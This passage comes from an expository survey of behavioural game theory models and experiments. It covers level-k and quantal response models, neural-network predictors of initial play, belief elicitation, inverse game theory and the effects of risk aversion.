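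In their work on richer level-0 rules, Wright and Leyton-Brown chose among such features by adding them one at a time to Spike-Poisson QCH. The fit to the training games kept improving with every feature, but beyond four, the predictions for held-out games got worse. The four they kept select

- the action with the highest possible payoff
- the action with the best worst case
- the actions that can lead to the fairest outcome
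- the action that pays most if both players do the same.

Fairness received by far the largest weight, followed by the highest possible payoff.

Choosing features by their held-out scores slightly inflates those scores, because the held-out games have then influenced the model. Wright and Leyton-Brown also ran an automated search that kept the final test games out of the selection. The resulting 13-parameter model included the same four features, along with graded versions in which an action gains appeal in proportion to, say, its highest possible payoff. A model with a shorter feature list, containing only the four features and their graded versions, predicted about as well.

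The new level-0 rules improved level-k and cognitive hierarchy more than they improved Spike-Poisson QCH, which still predicted best but by a smaller margin. This suggests that quantal responses had helped partly by compensating for the poor assumption that level-0 players choose uniformly at random.

### Neural networks

A neural network might find better features than the four picked by hand. *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior* (Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) introduced such a network, which later work calls GameNet. It takes the game's payoff table and outputs a probability for each action. An ordinary network often overfitted the data and could handle only games of one size. GameNet applies the same weights to every cell of the table, so it works for any number of actions, and changing their order doesn't affect the prediction. It also passes on the largest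 value in each row and column, which lets the prediction for one cell depend on the others.

GameNet's feature layers predict level-0 play, and its action response layers add higher levels, each with its own precision, that respond to the lower ones. It predicted significantly better than the previous best model, which used Wright and Leyton-Brown's hand-built features.

The success of GameNet raised the question of whether its feature layers really describe level 0. Level-0 players are not supposed to reason about others, but a flexible network might learn to do so. d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, proved that GameNet's feature layers can. They set the weights of a three-layer network by hand so that it

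1. finds the largest of the column player's payoffs in each column
2. picks out the column that contains the largest of these
3. discards the row player's payoffs everywhere else
4. makes a logit response to the payoffs that remain.

This is a level-1 response to a column player who aims for their own largest payoff. The construction works whenever the payoffs lie within a fixed range and no two are too close together.

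They then designed ElementaryNet, whose level-0 part cannot reason in this way. The network first makes four copies of the payoff table, replacing the two payoffs in each cell with a single number. The copies contain the player's own payoffs, the opponent's payoffs, their sums and their differences. The network processes each copy separately and averages the resulting predictions.

In the running game, the sum is 9 for UL and 1 for every other cell. The sums alone don't show that UR and DL reward the column player while DR rewards the row player. To reason strategically, a player needs the opponent's payoffs to predict the opponent's choice, and then their own payoffs to respond to it. No single copy of the table contains enough information for both steps, and d'Eon and colleagues proved that averaging the predictions can't make up for this.

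The data covered 366 games and 26,553 choices, including those from the ten older studies and two large online ones. Each network was trained on 80% of the games, its settings were chosen using another 10%, and it was then used to predict choices in the remaining 10%. This was repeated 250 times because the results depended heavily on which games fell into which group.

They measured error by summing the squared differences between predicted and observed shares. d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, recommend this measure after working out which scoring rules satisfy a set of reasonable requirements. If a model predicts 77% for U and 23% for D, and the observed shares are 80% and 20%, the error is 0.03² + 0.03² = 0.0018.

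ElementaryNet without any higher levels predicted worse than Poisson-QCH with uniform level-0 players, a model with only two parameters. GameNet's feature layers alone did about as well as a quantal cognitive hierarchy with two hand-built features. When d'Eon and colleagues added a single quantal level to ElementaryNet, it predicted as well as the full GameNet. So a model has to connect the opponent's incentives with the player's own to predict these games well, and one explicit step of noisy strategic reasoning is enough to make that connection.

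Adding two or three levels instead of one made ElementaryNet's predictions substantially worse. d'Eon and colleagues suspect overfitting but leave the question open. The version with the four fixed tables did about as well as one that could learn its own combinations of the two payoffs, so the quantities economists had already identified seem to be good building blocks. d'Eon and colleagues also mention a complementary approach by Zhu and colleagues, in which a neural network adjusts the parameters of the strategic part of a model instead of its level-0 part.

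### Centipede games

In all the games so far, players move simultaneously. Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined whether quantal responses also help when players take turns, in *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*. In their centipede games, two players alternate for up to six stages. At each stage, the player whose turn it is either takes the larger share of a sum of money, which ends the game, or passes. In equilibrium, the first player takes at once. When 192 people played six versions of the game, play lasted until about the fourth stage on average.

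Hu and colleagues collected choices in three ways. People moved stage by stage, stated in advance what they would do at each of their three turns, or just named the turn at which they would take, if any. These are all the same game in standard theory, but level-0 play depends on the list of options. A random chooser takes at the first stage half the time when deciding stage by stage, but only a quarter of the time when picking from the four plans "first turn", "second turn", "third turn" and "never". Higher-level players who expect this should also wait longer. As predicted, games lasted slightly longer when people only named a turn, ending at stage 4.00 on average instead of 3.86.

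Three models, fitted to all the choices together, gave these results.

| Model | Log-likelihood | Average level τ |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy for sequential games | −4,270 | 1.25 |
| Quantal response equilibrium for sequential games | −3,986 | none |
| Cognitive hierarchy with quantal responses | −3,927 | 4.03 |

Adding quantal responses to the cognitive hierarchy took one extra parameter and raised the log-likelihood by 343, which means the model gave a typical choice about 8% more probability. A useless parameter would add about half a point on average, so overfitting can't explain the improvement. The combined model also fitted better than quantal response equilibrium overall, but the two models did not differ significantly when people stated what they would do at every turn.

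These figures measure fit, but the experiment also came close to testing prediction. Hu and colleagues had fitted the noiseless cognitive hierarchy to a small pilot study and used it to choose three games in which the method of collecting choices should matter a lot and three in which it should matter little. The sizes of the effects did not follow this pattern, and two of the three effects predicted to be small were significant. When they refitted the pilot data with quantal responses, the model predicted the largest effects in two games, one of them from the "small" group, and the effects were larger in those two. This supports the quantal version, although they made the calculation after seeing the results.

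The estimated average level more than tripled, from 1.25 to 4.03, when the model allowed higher-level players to make mistakes. With Poisson levels, this lowers the share of level-0 players from 29% to 2%. Wright and Leyton-Brown's pooled data show a smaller shift in the same direction, from an average level of about 0.73 in Poisson cognitive hierarchy to 1.12 in Poisson-QCH. If only level-0 players can choose badly, the model attributes every bad choice to them, which raises their estimated share. Estimates of how deeply people reason therefore depend on what the model assumes about their mistakes.

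### Prediction and mental processes

Wright and Leyton-Brown believe that people actually reason step by step about others. They are less sure about their model's other ingredient, the assumption that people make an error less often the more payoff it loses them. This assumption may describe how people reason, or it may just be closer to observed behaviour than assuming all errors are equally likely. Testing the model's predictions can't show which reading is right, because both lead to the same formula.

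One reason for doubt is that quantal response accounts for the model's errors as well as people's own, as Wright and Leyton-Brown point out in their paper on level-0 rules. Suppose some row players avoid an action because they find its outcomes unfair. A model in which people care only about money will treat their choices as mistakes, and its fitted precision will be lower. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added the four simple features, the estimated precision rose slightly, which they say may simply reflect the better description of level 0.

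Models that predict equally well can also describe very different populations. Poisson-QCH and the version with levels up to 3 had almost identical scores, and a version with levels up to 4 scored only slightly higher. The three models gave similar shares of level-0 players but otherwise very different distributions of levels. When Wright and Leyton-Brown added the graded features to Spike-Poisson QCH, the level-0 share rose from 37% to 65%, and the version with those features predicted best.

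The fitting procedure recovered the parameters of a simulated QLk population, as the previous section described. But if real people follow some other rule, the procedure will still return three precisions and two population shares. These estimates may predict play in new games fairly well even if they don't describe how any of the players chose.

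## Noisy choices or mistaken beliefs

A column player who picks L and R almost equally often in the running game may be choosing carelessly, or may be choosing with some care but expecting the row player to be careless. R is better than L only to the extent that the row player favours U, so a column player who doesn't expect the row player to favour U much has little reason to prefer R.

In QLk, level-2 column players expect U with probability 1/[1 + exp(−4 × λ1(2))], where λ1(2) is the belief precision, the precision they attribute to level-1 row players. Their choices then follow

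log odds of R over L = λ2 × (2 × expected share of U − 1)

The bracket is the payoff advantage of R as these players see it. Choices in this game identify only the product of λ2 and the bracket, so a low λ2 can offset a high belief precision, and vice versa.

| Own precision λ2 | Belief precision λ1(2) | Expected share of U | Perceived advantage of R | Share of L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.025 | 52% | 0.05 | 47.5% |
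| 0.5 | 0.1 | 60% | 0.20 | 47.5% |
| 0.13 | 0.5 | 88% | 0.76 | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | infinite | 100% | 1 | 47.5% |

An experimenter can separate the middle two rows by fixing the belief. Suppose the experimenter tells column players that a computer will choose U 88% of the time. Players with a precision of 0.5 now choose L 41% of the time, while those with a precision of 0.13 still choose it 47.5% of the time.

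Raising the row player's prize from 9 to 41 has nearly the same effect. Players who attribute a precision of 0.1 to their opponents expect them to play U 88% of the time after the change, and they play L less often, 41% of the time. Players who attribute a precision of 0.5 already expected U 88% of the time before the change, so their expectation can't rise much, and they still play L 47% of the time.

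### The belief precision in the fitted model

The payoffs vary across the 142 games, so the data should contain some information about both precisions. Wright and Leyton-Brown used the pooled choices to calculate posterior distributions for QLk's parameters. The posterior medians were 0.16 for λ1, 0.56 for λ2 and 0.05 for the belief precision, with payoffs in cents. For a choice between two actions, these values mean the following.

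| | Precision | Picks the better action when it is worth 5 cents more | When it is worth 10 cents more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level-1 players | 0.16 | 69% | 83% |
| Level-1 players, as level-2 players imagine them | 0.05 | 56% | 62% |
| Level-2 players | 0.56 | 94% | 99.6% |

Taken literally, the estimates imply that about a quarter of the population chooses very carefully but thinks everyone else chooses almost at random. The pooled data show the gap between 0.05 and 0.16 particularly clearly, so we can't attribute it to an imprecise estimate.

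The gap may be real. Wright and Leyton-Brown suggest that thinking two steps ahead could be so demanding that people predict others badly. But they also worry that the number is low because it stands in for level-0 players, whom real people may take into account when predicting others.

In the running game, players who believe they face three level-0 players for every four level-1 players with a precision of 0.5 expect the same play as if every opponent were level-1 with a precision of 0.23. A researcher who fits QLk to these players will report that they attribute a precision of 0.23 to level-1 opponents whose true precision is 0.5, although they have not underestimated anyone's precision.

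We can make the same comparison with the fitted values, which put 32% of people at level 0 and 42% at level 1. When a level-1 player's better action is worth 5 cents more than the other, the mixture of the two levels looks like a single group with a precision of 0.09. That precision falls to 0.08 at 10 cents and 0.05 at 25 cents. So level-0 players could account for the whole anomaly if the stakes that matter most in the data are around 25 cents, but only part of it if those stakes are smaller.

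Wright and Leyton-Brown's comparison of 29 model versions provides some evidence on this, because only some versions let players be wrong about others' precision. If false beliefs about precision helped only by substituting for level-0 players, they should stop helping in models with cognitive-hierarchy beliefs, where players already take level 0 into account. The table shows how much letting players be wrong improves the prediction score, in powers of ten.

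| Version | Level-k beliefs | Cognitive-hierarchy beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to level 2, separate precisions | 5.3 | 1.0 |
| Up to level 2, one precision | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Up to level 3, separate precisions | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| Up to level 3, one precision | 6.4 | 2.7 |

The improvement is smaller with cognitive-hierarchy beliefs in every row. It nearly disappears in the first row but remains statistically significant in the other three. Level-0 players seem to explain a good part of the low belief precision, but not all of it. Some underestimation of others, or some other flaw in the model, explains the rest.

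Higher stakes could separate the two explanations more directly. If the prize in the running game rises to 21, players with a belief precision of 0.23 expect U with probability 91%. Players who believe they face the mixture expect it with probability 78%, and no prize could raise that above 79%, because three sevenths of their imagined opponents ignore payoffs. But if both groups choose with a precision of 0.5, the first plays L 40% of the time and the second 43%. The 13-point difference in beliefs produces only a 3-point difference in choices, which is a good reason to ask players what they expect.

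### Level-0 players or mistakes

The share of level-0 players is uncertain in Lk, where higher levels make mistakes at a fixed rate. Wright and Leyton-Brown's median estimate was 18%, with an interval of 1% to 42%.

Suppose row players choose U 80% of the time. In Lk, 40% of them may be level 0 while the rest never err, nobody may be level 0 while everyone errs 20% of the time, or 20% may be level 0 while the others err 12.5% of the time. Changing the prize doesn't help distinguish these cases as long as U remains the best response, because neither level-0 play nor Lk's error rate depends on the stakes.

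In QLk, players are less likely to make mistakes that lose them more payoff. Its estimate of the level-0 share is 32%, with a much narrower interval. This estimate depends on the logit rule describing mistakes accurately. If some people who reason about others also slip occasionally, however much payoff they lose, QLk will count those slips as level-0 play.

Earlier estimates of the level-0 share vary widely. Stahl and Wilson put it at 0% in their 1994 paper, although the estimated shares in that paper add up to more than 1, and at 17% in their 1995 paper. Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski estimated it at 37% by fitting a level-k model, and at 20% to 42% by evaluating the strategies subjects reported. Some researchers simply set the share to zero. Wright and Leyton-Brown accept that a high estimate may result from a wrong model. But they found many level-0 players even in models that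 accounted for errors in another way, and they think a substantial share of people really do choose without considering the other player.

### Separate precisions for oneself and for others

Georg Weizsäcker studied the same question using quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In *Ignoring the rationality of others* (2003), he estimated two variants of QRE in which players can be wrong about their opponents. Each variant has one parameter for how precisely a player responds and another for how precisely the player thinks the opponent responds, and both parameters vary across people.

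Suppose each player in the running game has a precision of 0.5 but believes the other's is 0.1. Each calculates the QRE that would hold if the other's precision were 0.1 and plays their own part in it. Column players expect row players to choose U 59% of the time, and they choose L 48% of the time. Row players expect column players to choose almost randomly, so they pursue the prize by choosing U 87% of the time. In an ordinary QRE, where everyone has the same precision, column players choose L at most 37% of the time when row players choose U 87% of the time.

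Weizsäcker fitted his models to three experimental data sets. On average, people played as if they significantly underestimated how precisely their opponents would respond. This agrees with the low belief precision in QLk, although his models have no level-0 players.

The "as if" matters because the estimates come from choices. The shares in the example, 87% for U and 48% for L, also arise in a QRE with correct beliefs if precision is 0.51 for row players and 0.13 for column players. We can't tell from a single game whether column players are careful but have a low opinion of others, or careless but right about them. Fitting many games helps only if people keep the same two precisions from game to game. A later section covers reasons to doubt that they do.

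### Noise in beliefs instead of choices

All these models treat a player's belief as fixed and make the choice random. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, made the belief random instead. In his noisy belief equilibrium, players always choose a best response to their belief, but that belief varies at random around what their opponents actually do. The variation could come from mistakes in working out the game, from imperfect information about opponents, or from disagreement among people who each hold a steady belief.

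Like regular QRE, the theory consists of conditions and has no set formula. Two of them are technical and guarantee that an equilibrium exists. The other two concern behaviour:

- **Belief responsiveness:** if the opponent chooses an action more often, the whole distribution of beliefs about that action shifts upwards.
- **Unbiasedness:** beliefs are too high exactly as often as they are too low.

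In the running game, a row player chooses U whenever she believes the chance of L is above 10%, and a column player chooses L whenever he believes the chance of U is below 50%. Suppose row players chose U less than half the time. Then more than half of column players' beliefs would fall below 50%, so column players would choose L more than half the time. More than half of row players' beliefs would then lie above 10%, so row players would choose U more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

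So U must have a probability of at least 0.5, and a similar argument for L gives exactly the region that regular QRE allows. Friedman proved that the two regions coincide in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium requires both players to randomise, so noisy beliefs can explain any choice frequencies in a single such game that noisy choices can explain. Noisy beliefs also predict that a larger prize makes row players choose U more often.

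The two theories make different predictions when the experimenter multiplies the payoffs. Doubling every payoff leaves each best response unchanged, so a noisy belief equilibrium does not change. In a logit QRE with λ = 0.5, doubling the payoffs has the same effect as raising λ to 1, which increases U from 83% to 89% and reduces L from 42% to 31%. Friedman found that the two theories fit about equally well in single games and in groups of games with similar payoffs. Across games with very different payoff scales, the noisy belief model fit and predicted better.

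They also make different predictions about bad actions. A player who always best responds never chooses an action that no reasonable belief could support. In the traveller's dilemma this leaves only the lowest claim, so a single claim of 181 would refute the theory. Friedman therefore added a small probability that players choose uniformly at random. This can explain the high claims, because once a few players claim at random, others can overestimate how many will claim a lot.

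### Asking people what they expect

If choice frequencies alone can't separate noisy choices from noisy beliefs, experimenters can measure beliefs directly. They ask subjects how likely the opponent is to take each action, and pay them more for accurate answers.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had subjects play 14 games with three actions per player and state their beliefs about the same games. On average, subjects failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half the games.

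Quantal response allows for such failures, so they don't necessarily mean that the beliefs were irrelevant. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker fitted a statistical model with decision noise to the choices and stated beliefs together, and still rejected the hypothesis that the same beliefs produced both. The stated beliefs reflected deeper strategic thinking than the choices did. For example, a player might say that the opponent will behave like a level-1 player, which calls for the level-2 action, and then choose the level-1 action. Noise centred on the right action doesn't consistently shift choices towards a lower level.

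A larger set of results, from the thirteen games that *S Equilibrium* (2023) analyses, is also evidence against correct beliefs. Average beliefs differed from average choices in every game, contrary to QRE. People chose the best of three replies to their stated beliefs 63.8% of the time, the second best 25.6% and the worst 10.6%, which is the ordering that quantal response predicts. Only 3.7% of beliefs were ones that a level-k player would hold, which is a serious problem for noiseless level-k but a milder one for QLk, in which level-2 players expect their opponents' choices to be spread out.

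Most of the wrong beliefs did little harm, because in 78% of cases the stated belief and the opponents' actual play had the same best response.

In *M Equilibrium*, Goeree and Louis (2017) built a theory around this kind of harmless error. They object that QRE requires all players to hold identical and exactly correct beliefs, which players could find only by solving equations that have no exact solution. M equilibrium has two weaker requirements. Players choose an action more often the higher its expected payoff ranks under their beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong, but they must rank the actions in the same order as the opponents' actual choices would.

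In the running game, this again gives the same region as regular QRE. Column players may hold any belief that gives U a probability above 50%, and row players any belief that gives L a probability above 10%. One row player can expect L 20% of the time and another 90%, and both still have reason to favour U.

Goeree and Louis tested this with five versions of a game similar to the running game. Nash equilibrium, several forms of QRE and level-k each predicted that play would be the same in all five versions. The subjects' choices and beliefs differed substantially between versions, and in no version did beliefs match choices. M equilibrium allows for all of these results and doesn't require estimating a precision, but it predicts only a region, not where in that region play will fall.

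### How much beliefs vary

People who disagree don't necessarily have noisy beliefs, since each may hold a steady opinion. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked the same people about the same game five times to measure the noise in each person's beliefs.

Their games were versions of the running game. With payoffs divided by 20, the prize in UL ranged from 0.05 to 4. In the main treatment, 110 students first played 20 rounds in which they only chose actions. In another 40 rounds, they stated a belief about what people in the other role had done in the first part, and then chose an action. They played other games between repetitions and received no feedback until the end.

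A typical person's five stated beliefs about the same game spanned 23 percentage points. Learning can't explain this, because there was nothing to learn from and most people's answers showed no trend. At least some of the variation was in the beliefs that guided people's choices, and not just careless reporting, because when a person stated a higher belief than usual, their action tended to change accordingly.

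Friedman and Ward then fitted a model with both kinds of noise to each person's data. They predicted how often the person would choose each action if only the beliefs varied, and how often if only the choices were noisy. On average, the two predictions were about equally accurate. Noise in beliefs therefore mattered about as much as the noise in choices that λ is meant to describe, and ignoring noise in beliefs risks biasing the estimate of λ.

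The experiment also tested the theories' conditions separately. As regular QRE requires, people usually chose the better action given their stated belief, and did so more often when its payoff advantage was larger. Beliefs moved in the right direction when the prize changed, as noisy belief equilibrium requires. But beliefs were not centred on what opponents did. This contradicts both QRE, which assumes beliefs are exactly right, and noisy belief equilibrium, which assumes they are right on average.

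A model that allows noise in both choices and beliefs is harder to refute with choice data alone than a model that allows only one. With a prize of 4, QRE and noisy belief equilibrium each permit 15% of all possible combinations of choice frequencies, while a model with both kinds of noise permits 51%. The combined model is much easier to refute when the data also include beliefs.

### Levels that lead to the same choice

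Stated beliefs can also help identify a person's level. Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, used them in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each round had a 75% chance of leading to another. In each of 25 games, 394 students chose one of ten strategies for the whole game, such as "always defect" or "tit for tat". In the first and last games, they also stated how likely others were to choose each strategy.

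People may choose "always defect" for different reasons. A level-1 player believes that others pick among the ten strategies at random, while a level-2 player expects opponents to always defect. A third person may choose the same strategy out of confusion or imitation, and hold a belief that fits neither level. Since all three make the same choice, only their beliefs can distinguish them.

Gill and Rosokha had to allow for errors in both stated beliefs and strategies. They counted a person as level 1 if the stated belief was close enough to uniform and the strategy was close enough to a best response to that belief, measuring closeness by the proportion of payoff lost. Hardly anybody fits a level if the tolerance is too strict, and many people fit both if it is too loose, so they chose the tolerance that put the most people in exactly one level. A substantial fraction qualified as level 1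 or level 2, and people with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be level 2.

The method separates levels, but it can't show whether beliefs or choices are noisier because it applies the same tolerance to both.

### Whether people act on the beliefs they state

All of this evidence assumes that people report the beliefs they act on, but asking people for their beliefs can change how they play. In Friedman and Ward's experiment, row players became less likely to choose the level-1 action once they had to state beliefs. Another 54 people played both parts without stating beliefs, and their choices did not change. Friedman and Ward suspect that being asked made row players think harder about their opponents.

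Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, observed a similar effect in a repeated game, but only in the early periods and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found mostly insignificant effects. An effect confined to early periods is still a problem for models of initial play, because these models describe early choices.

Another doubt is that people may have no single belief to report. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list seven earlier studies in which people chose the best response to their stated beliefs between 52% and 89% of the time. They propose that a person has a range of possible beliefs in mind and draws one from it whenever a task calls for a belief. The belief a person acts on can then differ from the one they report.

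Suppose a column player in the running game draws a new belief each time, and seven draws in ten put the probability of U above 50%. The player always best responds to the current draw, so she chooses R 70% of the time. If her reported belief comes from a fresh draw, it will agree with her action in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%, of cases. She will look careless even though she never makes a mistake in choosing. A researcher who assumed a constant belief of 88% in U would explain the same choices with a precision of 1.1.

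Wolff and Folli tested the idea by having 55 people pick one of four labelled boxes and win 7 euros if an earlier participant had picked a different one. Before choosing, they saw up to 360 of the earlier choices. About 68% of their choices were best responses to the beliefs they stated afterwards, and more information did not raise that share. In the proposed model, information that confirms a person's first impression narrows the range of beliefs, while information that contradicts it can widen the range. Here the two effects cancelled out.

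In a follow-up, Wolff and Folli asked people to state the same belief twice, seven seconds apart, with no new information. People often gave different answers, mostly when the model predicted they would. When people were more uncertain, their actions were less consistent with their beliefs, even after Wolff and Folli controlled for the payoff lost through mistakes, which is the only thing that drives errors in a quantal response model.

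However, completely separate draws can't fully explain the results. They would make variation in a person's reported beliefs unrelated to that person's actions, but Friedman and Ward found a strong relationship. Their subjects stated a belief immediately before acting on it, whereas Wolff and Folli's subjects acted first. A belief may therefore last long enough to guide the next decision, but not until the next question about the same game.

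## Payoff units, risk attitudes and other motives

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that players care only about their own money and value every extra cent equally. Real players may dislike risk or care about what the other person earns. If a researcher leaves out such motives, the error ends up in the fitted λ, because the logit rule always multiplies λ by a payoff.

### Precision times payoff

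In the earlier example where 80 of 100 row players choose U against a coin-tossing computer, the fitted λ is 0.35 per unit of payoff. That is 0.35 per dollar if a unit is a dollar, and 3.5 per dollar if it is ten cents. Somebody who saw only the choices couldn't tell imprecise players with a lot at stake from players who are ten times as precise and have a tenth as much at stake.

Experimenters set the payoffs in their games, but the payoffs in a market or a cyberattack are usually unknown. Inverse game theory is the study of how to infer them from the way people play. In *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) infer payoffs by assuming that the players are in a logit QRE, so the log odds of one action over another equal λ times the difference in their expected payoffs.

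In the running game, the QRE at λ = 0.5 gives U a probability of 83.1% and L a probability of 41.8%. The log odds are 1.59 for U over D and −0.33 for L over R. Dividing these by λ gives the differences in expected payoff, 3.18 for the row player and −0.66 for the column player. Liao and colleagues set up m + n − 2 equations of this kind for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss and the players have m and n actions. They assume that every payoff is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, and prove that the weights have a unique solution when enough of the equations are independent.

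Their method takes λ as known. A researcher who assumed λ = 1 in the running game would estimate payoff differences at half their true size, and the model would still match the observed play perfectly.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate the payoffs together with the noise, expressed as the temperature 1/λ. Doubling both the temperature and every payoff leaves play unchanged, so they also assume that the researcher already knows the overall size of the payoff weights, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. They first estimate the ratio of the weights to the temperature, then scale it to the known size. The method fails if all play is uniform, because the ratio is then zero.

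They tested this on simulated zero-sum games with ten actions per player, five weights and a true temperature of 2. With 10,000 observations, the average error in the weights was 0.12. The older method had an error of 0.14 with the true temperature, 0.50 with an assumed temperature of 1, and 1.04 with an assumed temperature of 4. The true weights have an overall size of 1, so halving them all would by itself produce an error of 0.5, and doubling them all would produce an error of 1. Nearly all the error added by a wrong temperature is therefore in the overall scale of the weights.

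The new method replaces one piece of outside information with another, the assumed size of the weights. Virk and colleagues show that if this size is ten times too large, the estimated temperature will be ten times too high, although the relative weights stay accurate. The simulated players followed a QRE exactly, so we can't tell from the results how well the method would work on people.

A few known payoffs can be enough to fix the scale. Suppose a researcher knows every payoff in the running game except the prize in UL, and assumes that both players have the same λ. The column player's log odds of −0.33 equal λ × (1 − 2 × 0.831), so λ is 0.5. With that λ, the row player's log odds imply a prize of 9.

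### Four times the money

Laboratory experiments, where the stakes are known, can test whether λ per one cent of payoff stays the same when the stakes change. If it does, larger payoffs should make choices more precise. McKelvey and colleagues, whose study is the source of the running game, designed their experiment to test this. They recruited 96 people at Caltech, who played in groups of 12 for 50 rounds of each game, with random matching.

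Game A is the running game with payoffs in units of ten cents. Game B multiplies the column player's payoffs by four, and game C multiplies both players' payoffs by four. Game D is game A with a prize of 40 cents instead of 90. In Nash equilibrium, U has a probability of 50% in all four games, and L has a probability of 10% in games A, B and C and 20% in game D.

The table compares what people did with the QRE predictions for a constant λ of 1 per ten cents. The observed shares are averages of the session results in Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (2002).

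| Game | Row's payoff in UL, in DR | Column's payoff in UR and DL | QRE at λ = 1: U, L | Observed: U, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 89%, 31% | 64%, 23% |
| B | 90¢, 10¢ | 40¢ | 69%, 18% | 63%, 25% |
| C | 360¢, 40¢ | 40¢ | 74%, 13% | 59%, 26% |
| D | 40¢, 10¢ | 10¢ | 72%, 39% | 55%, 33% |

From game A to game B, column players have four times as much to lose, so they should respond more sharply to row players' preference for U by choosing L less often, which makes U less attractive. From game B to game C, row players should pursue the prize more eagerly. The observed shares hardly changed, and three of the four changes were in the opposite direction from the prediction. None of the four magnitude effects that McKelvey and colleagues predicted was statistically significant.

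The comparison of A with D fits QRE better. The share of U was higher when the prize was larger, which Nash equilibrium can't explain. But the evidence is weak, because only two groups played game D, and their shares of U were 46% and 64%.

When McKelvey and colleagues fitted each game separately, with payoffs measured in units of ten cents, λ was 5.38 in A, 0.75 in B, 1.97 in C and 7.33 in D. The largest value is almost ten times the smallest, although all the subjects came from the same pool. Game C has the payoffs of game A multiplied by four. If people responded only to relative payoffs, λ would therefore fall from 5.38 in A to a quarter of that, 1.35, in C. The estimate for C is much closer to 1.35 than to 5.38. The estimate for B fits neither a constant λ nor one that falls in proportion as payoffs rise.

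A model that mixes Nash equilibrium with uniform random choice fitted better than QRE in three of the four games, all except B. In game A, for example, it did better because random choice can raise L from the equilibrium 10% to the observed 23%, while QRE with λ = 5.38 puts L at only 11%. QRE gets closer on U, predicting 69% where the mixture stays at 50%. McKelvey and colleagues found that a version of QRE in which players differ in precision fitted significantly better. Alternatively, the players may have had the same precision but not valued money in proportion to its amount.

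### A wrong utility function

Economists model risk aversion with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. A common form is x^(1−r), where x is the amount of money and r measures risk aversion. Utility is linear in money when r = 0 and is the square root of money when r = 0.5.

For a square-root player facing a coin toss in the running game, the expected utility is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5 for U and (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 for D. The difference is 1, compared with 4 under linear utility. An 80% share for U then implies λ = ln 4, or 1.39, instead of 0.35. The two models fit the choices equally well, but their precision parameters differ by a factor of four.

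Multiplying the payoffs by four can separate them:

| | Utility difference | λ | Share of U | Share of U with payoffs × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear utility | 4 | 0.35 | 80% | 99.6% |
| Square-root utility | 1 | 1.39 | 80% | 94.1% |

Quadrupling the payoffs quadruples the utility difference if utility is linear, but only doubles it if utility is the square root of the payoff. In general, multiplying the payoffs by s multiplies utility differences by s^(1−r). A researcher who assumes linear utility will therefore find that λ falls as stakes rise, even if the players' precision with respect to utility is constant. Here the fitted λ would drop from 0.35 to 0.17.

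### Risk aversion in matching games

Goeree and colleagues designed a game in which risk aversion and noise push in opposite directions. Each player chooses between a safe action and a risky one, with payoffs in cents.

| | L (safe) | R (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| **U (safe)** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **D (risky)** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

With linear utility, R has a probability of at least one half in every QRE. Let p be the probability of U and q the probability of R. The row player gains 320q − 170 by choosing U instead of D, and the column player gains 170 − 320p by choosing R instead of L. If q were below one half, U would be the worse action for the row player, so p would also be below one half. But then R would be the better action for the column player, so q would be above one half, which is a contradiction. This holds whenever players choose the better action more often, whether or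 not their choices follow the logit formula.

In the experiment, 68 people played this game for ten rounds with changing partners. Column players chose R only 35% of the time, and L was the more common choice in all six sessions. QRE with linear utility therefore cannot explain these choices at any value of λ. Risk aversion makes L more attractive, and Goeree and colleagues prove that in the logit version of QRE, greater risk aversion always lowers the share of R.

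They then estimated r together with the noise. The estimate was 0.44 for the safe-and-risky game, 0.43 for the four games of McKelvey and colleagues, and 0.42 for three similar games that Jack Ochs had run. Ochs had paid people in lottery tickets to make them act as if they were neutral towards risk, but the 0.42 estimate suggests that they didn't.

The players of the safe-and-risky game also made ten choices between lotteries built from its payoffs, which provided an independent check on the game's estimate of r. These choices involve no opponent, so beliefs about other people can't affect them. The estimate from the lotteries was r = 0.31, somewhat lower than the estimate from the game but clearly above zero.

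Risk aversion also explains much of the prediction error in games A to D. With r = 0.43, a prize of 90 cents is worth only 3.5 times as much as 10 cents. Row players are then indifferent when column players choose L 22% of the time, instead of 10% under risk neutrality. This is close to the 23% to 26% observed in games A, B and C. In game D, the indifference point is 31%, and column players chose L 33% of the time.

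The next table compares two logit QREs with the data. The linear-utility version uses λ = 5 per ten cents, which is close to the best single value for these data. The risk-averse version uses r = 0.43 and λ = 3, with the utility of ten cents set to 1.

| Game | Observed: U, L | Linear utility: U, L | Risk-averse: U, L |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64%, 23% | 70%, 12% | 66%, 27% |
| B | 63%, 25% | 55%, 10% | 58%, 25% |
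| C | 59%, 26% | 55%, 10% | 59%, 23% |
| D | 55%, 33% | 63%, 22% | 60%, 35% |

The risk-averse version stays within about five percentage points of every observed share. It also predicts almost no change from B to C, in line with Goeree and colleagues' explanation of the missing magnitude effect. It is less accurate from A to B, where it predicts that U's share falls by eight points, but the observed fall was one point.

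Noise is still necessary. Without it, a risk-averse row player would choose U exactly half the time in games A to D, because that frequency keeps the column player indifferent.

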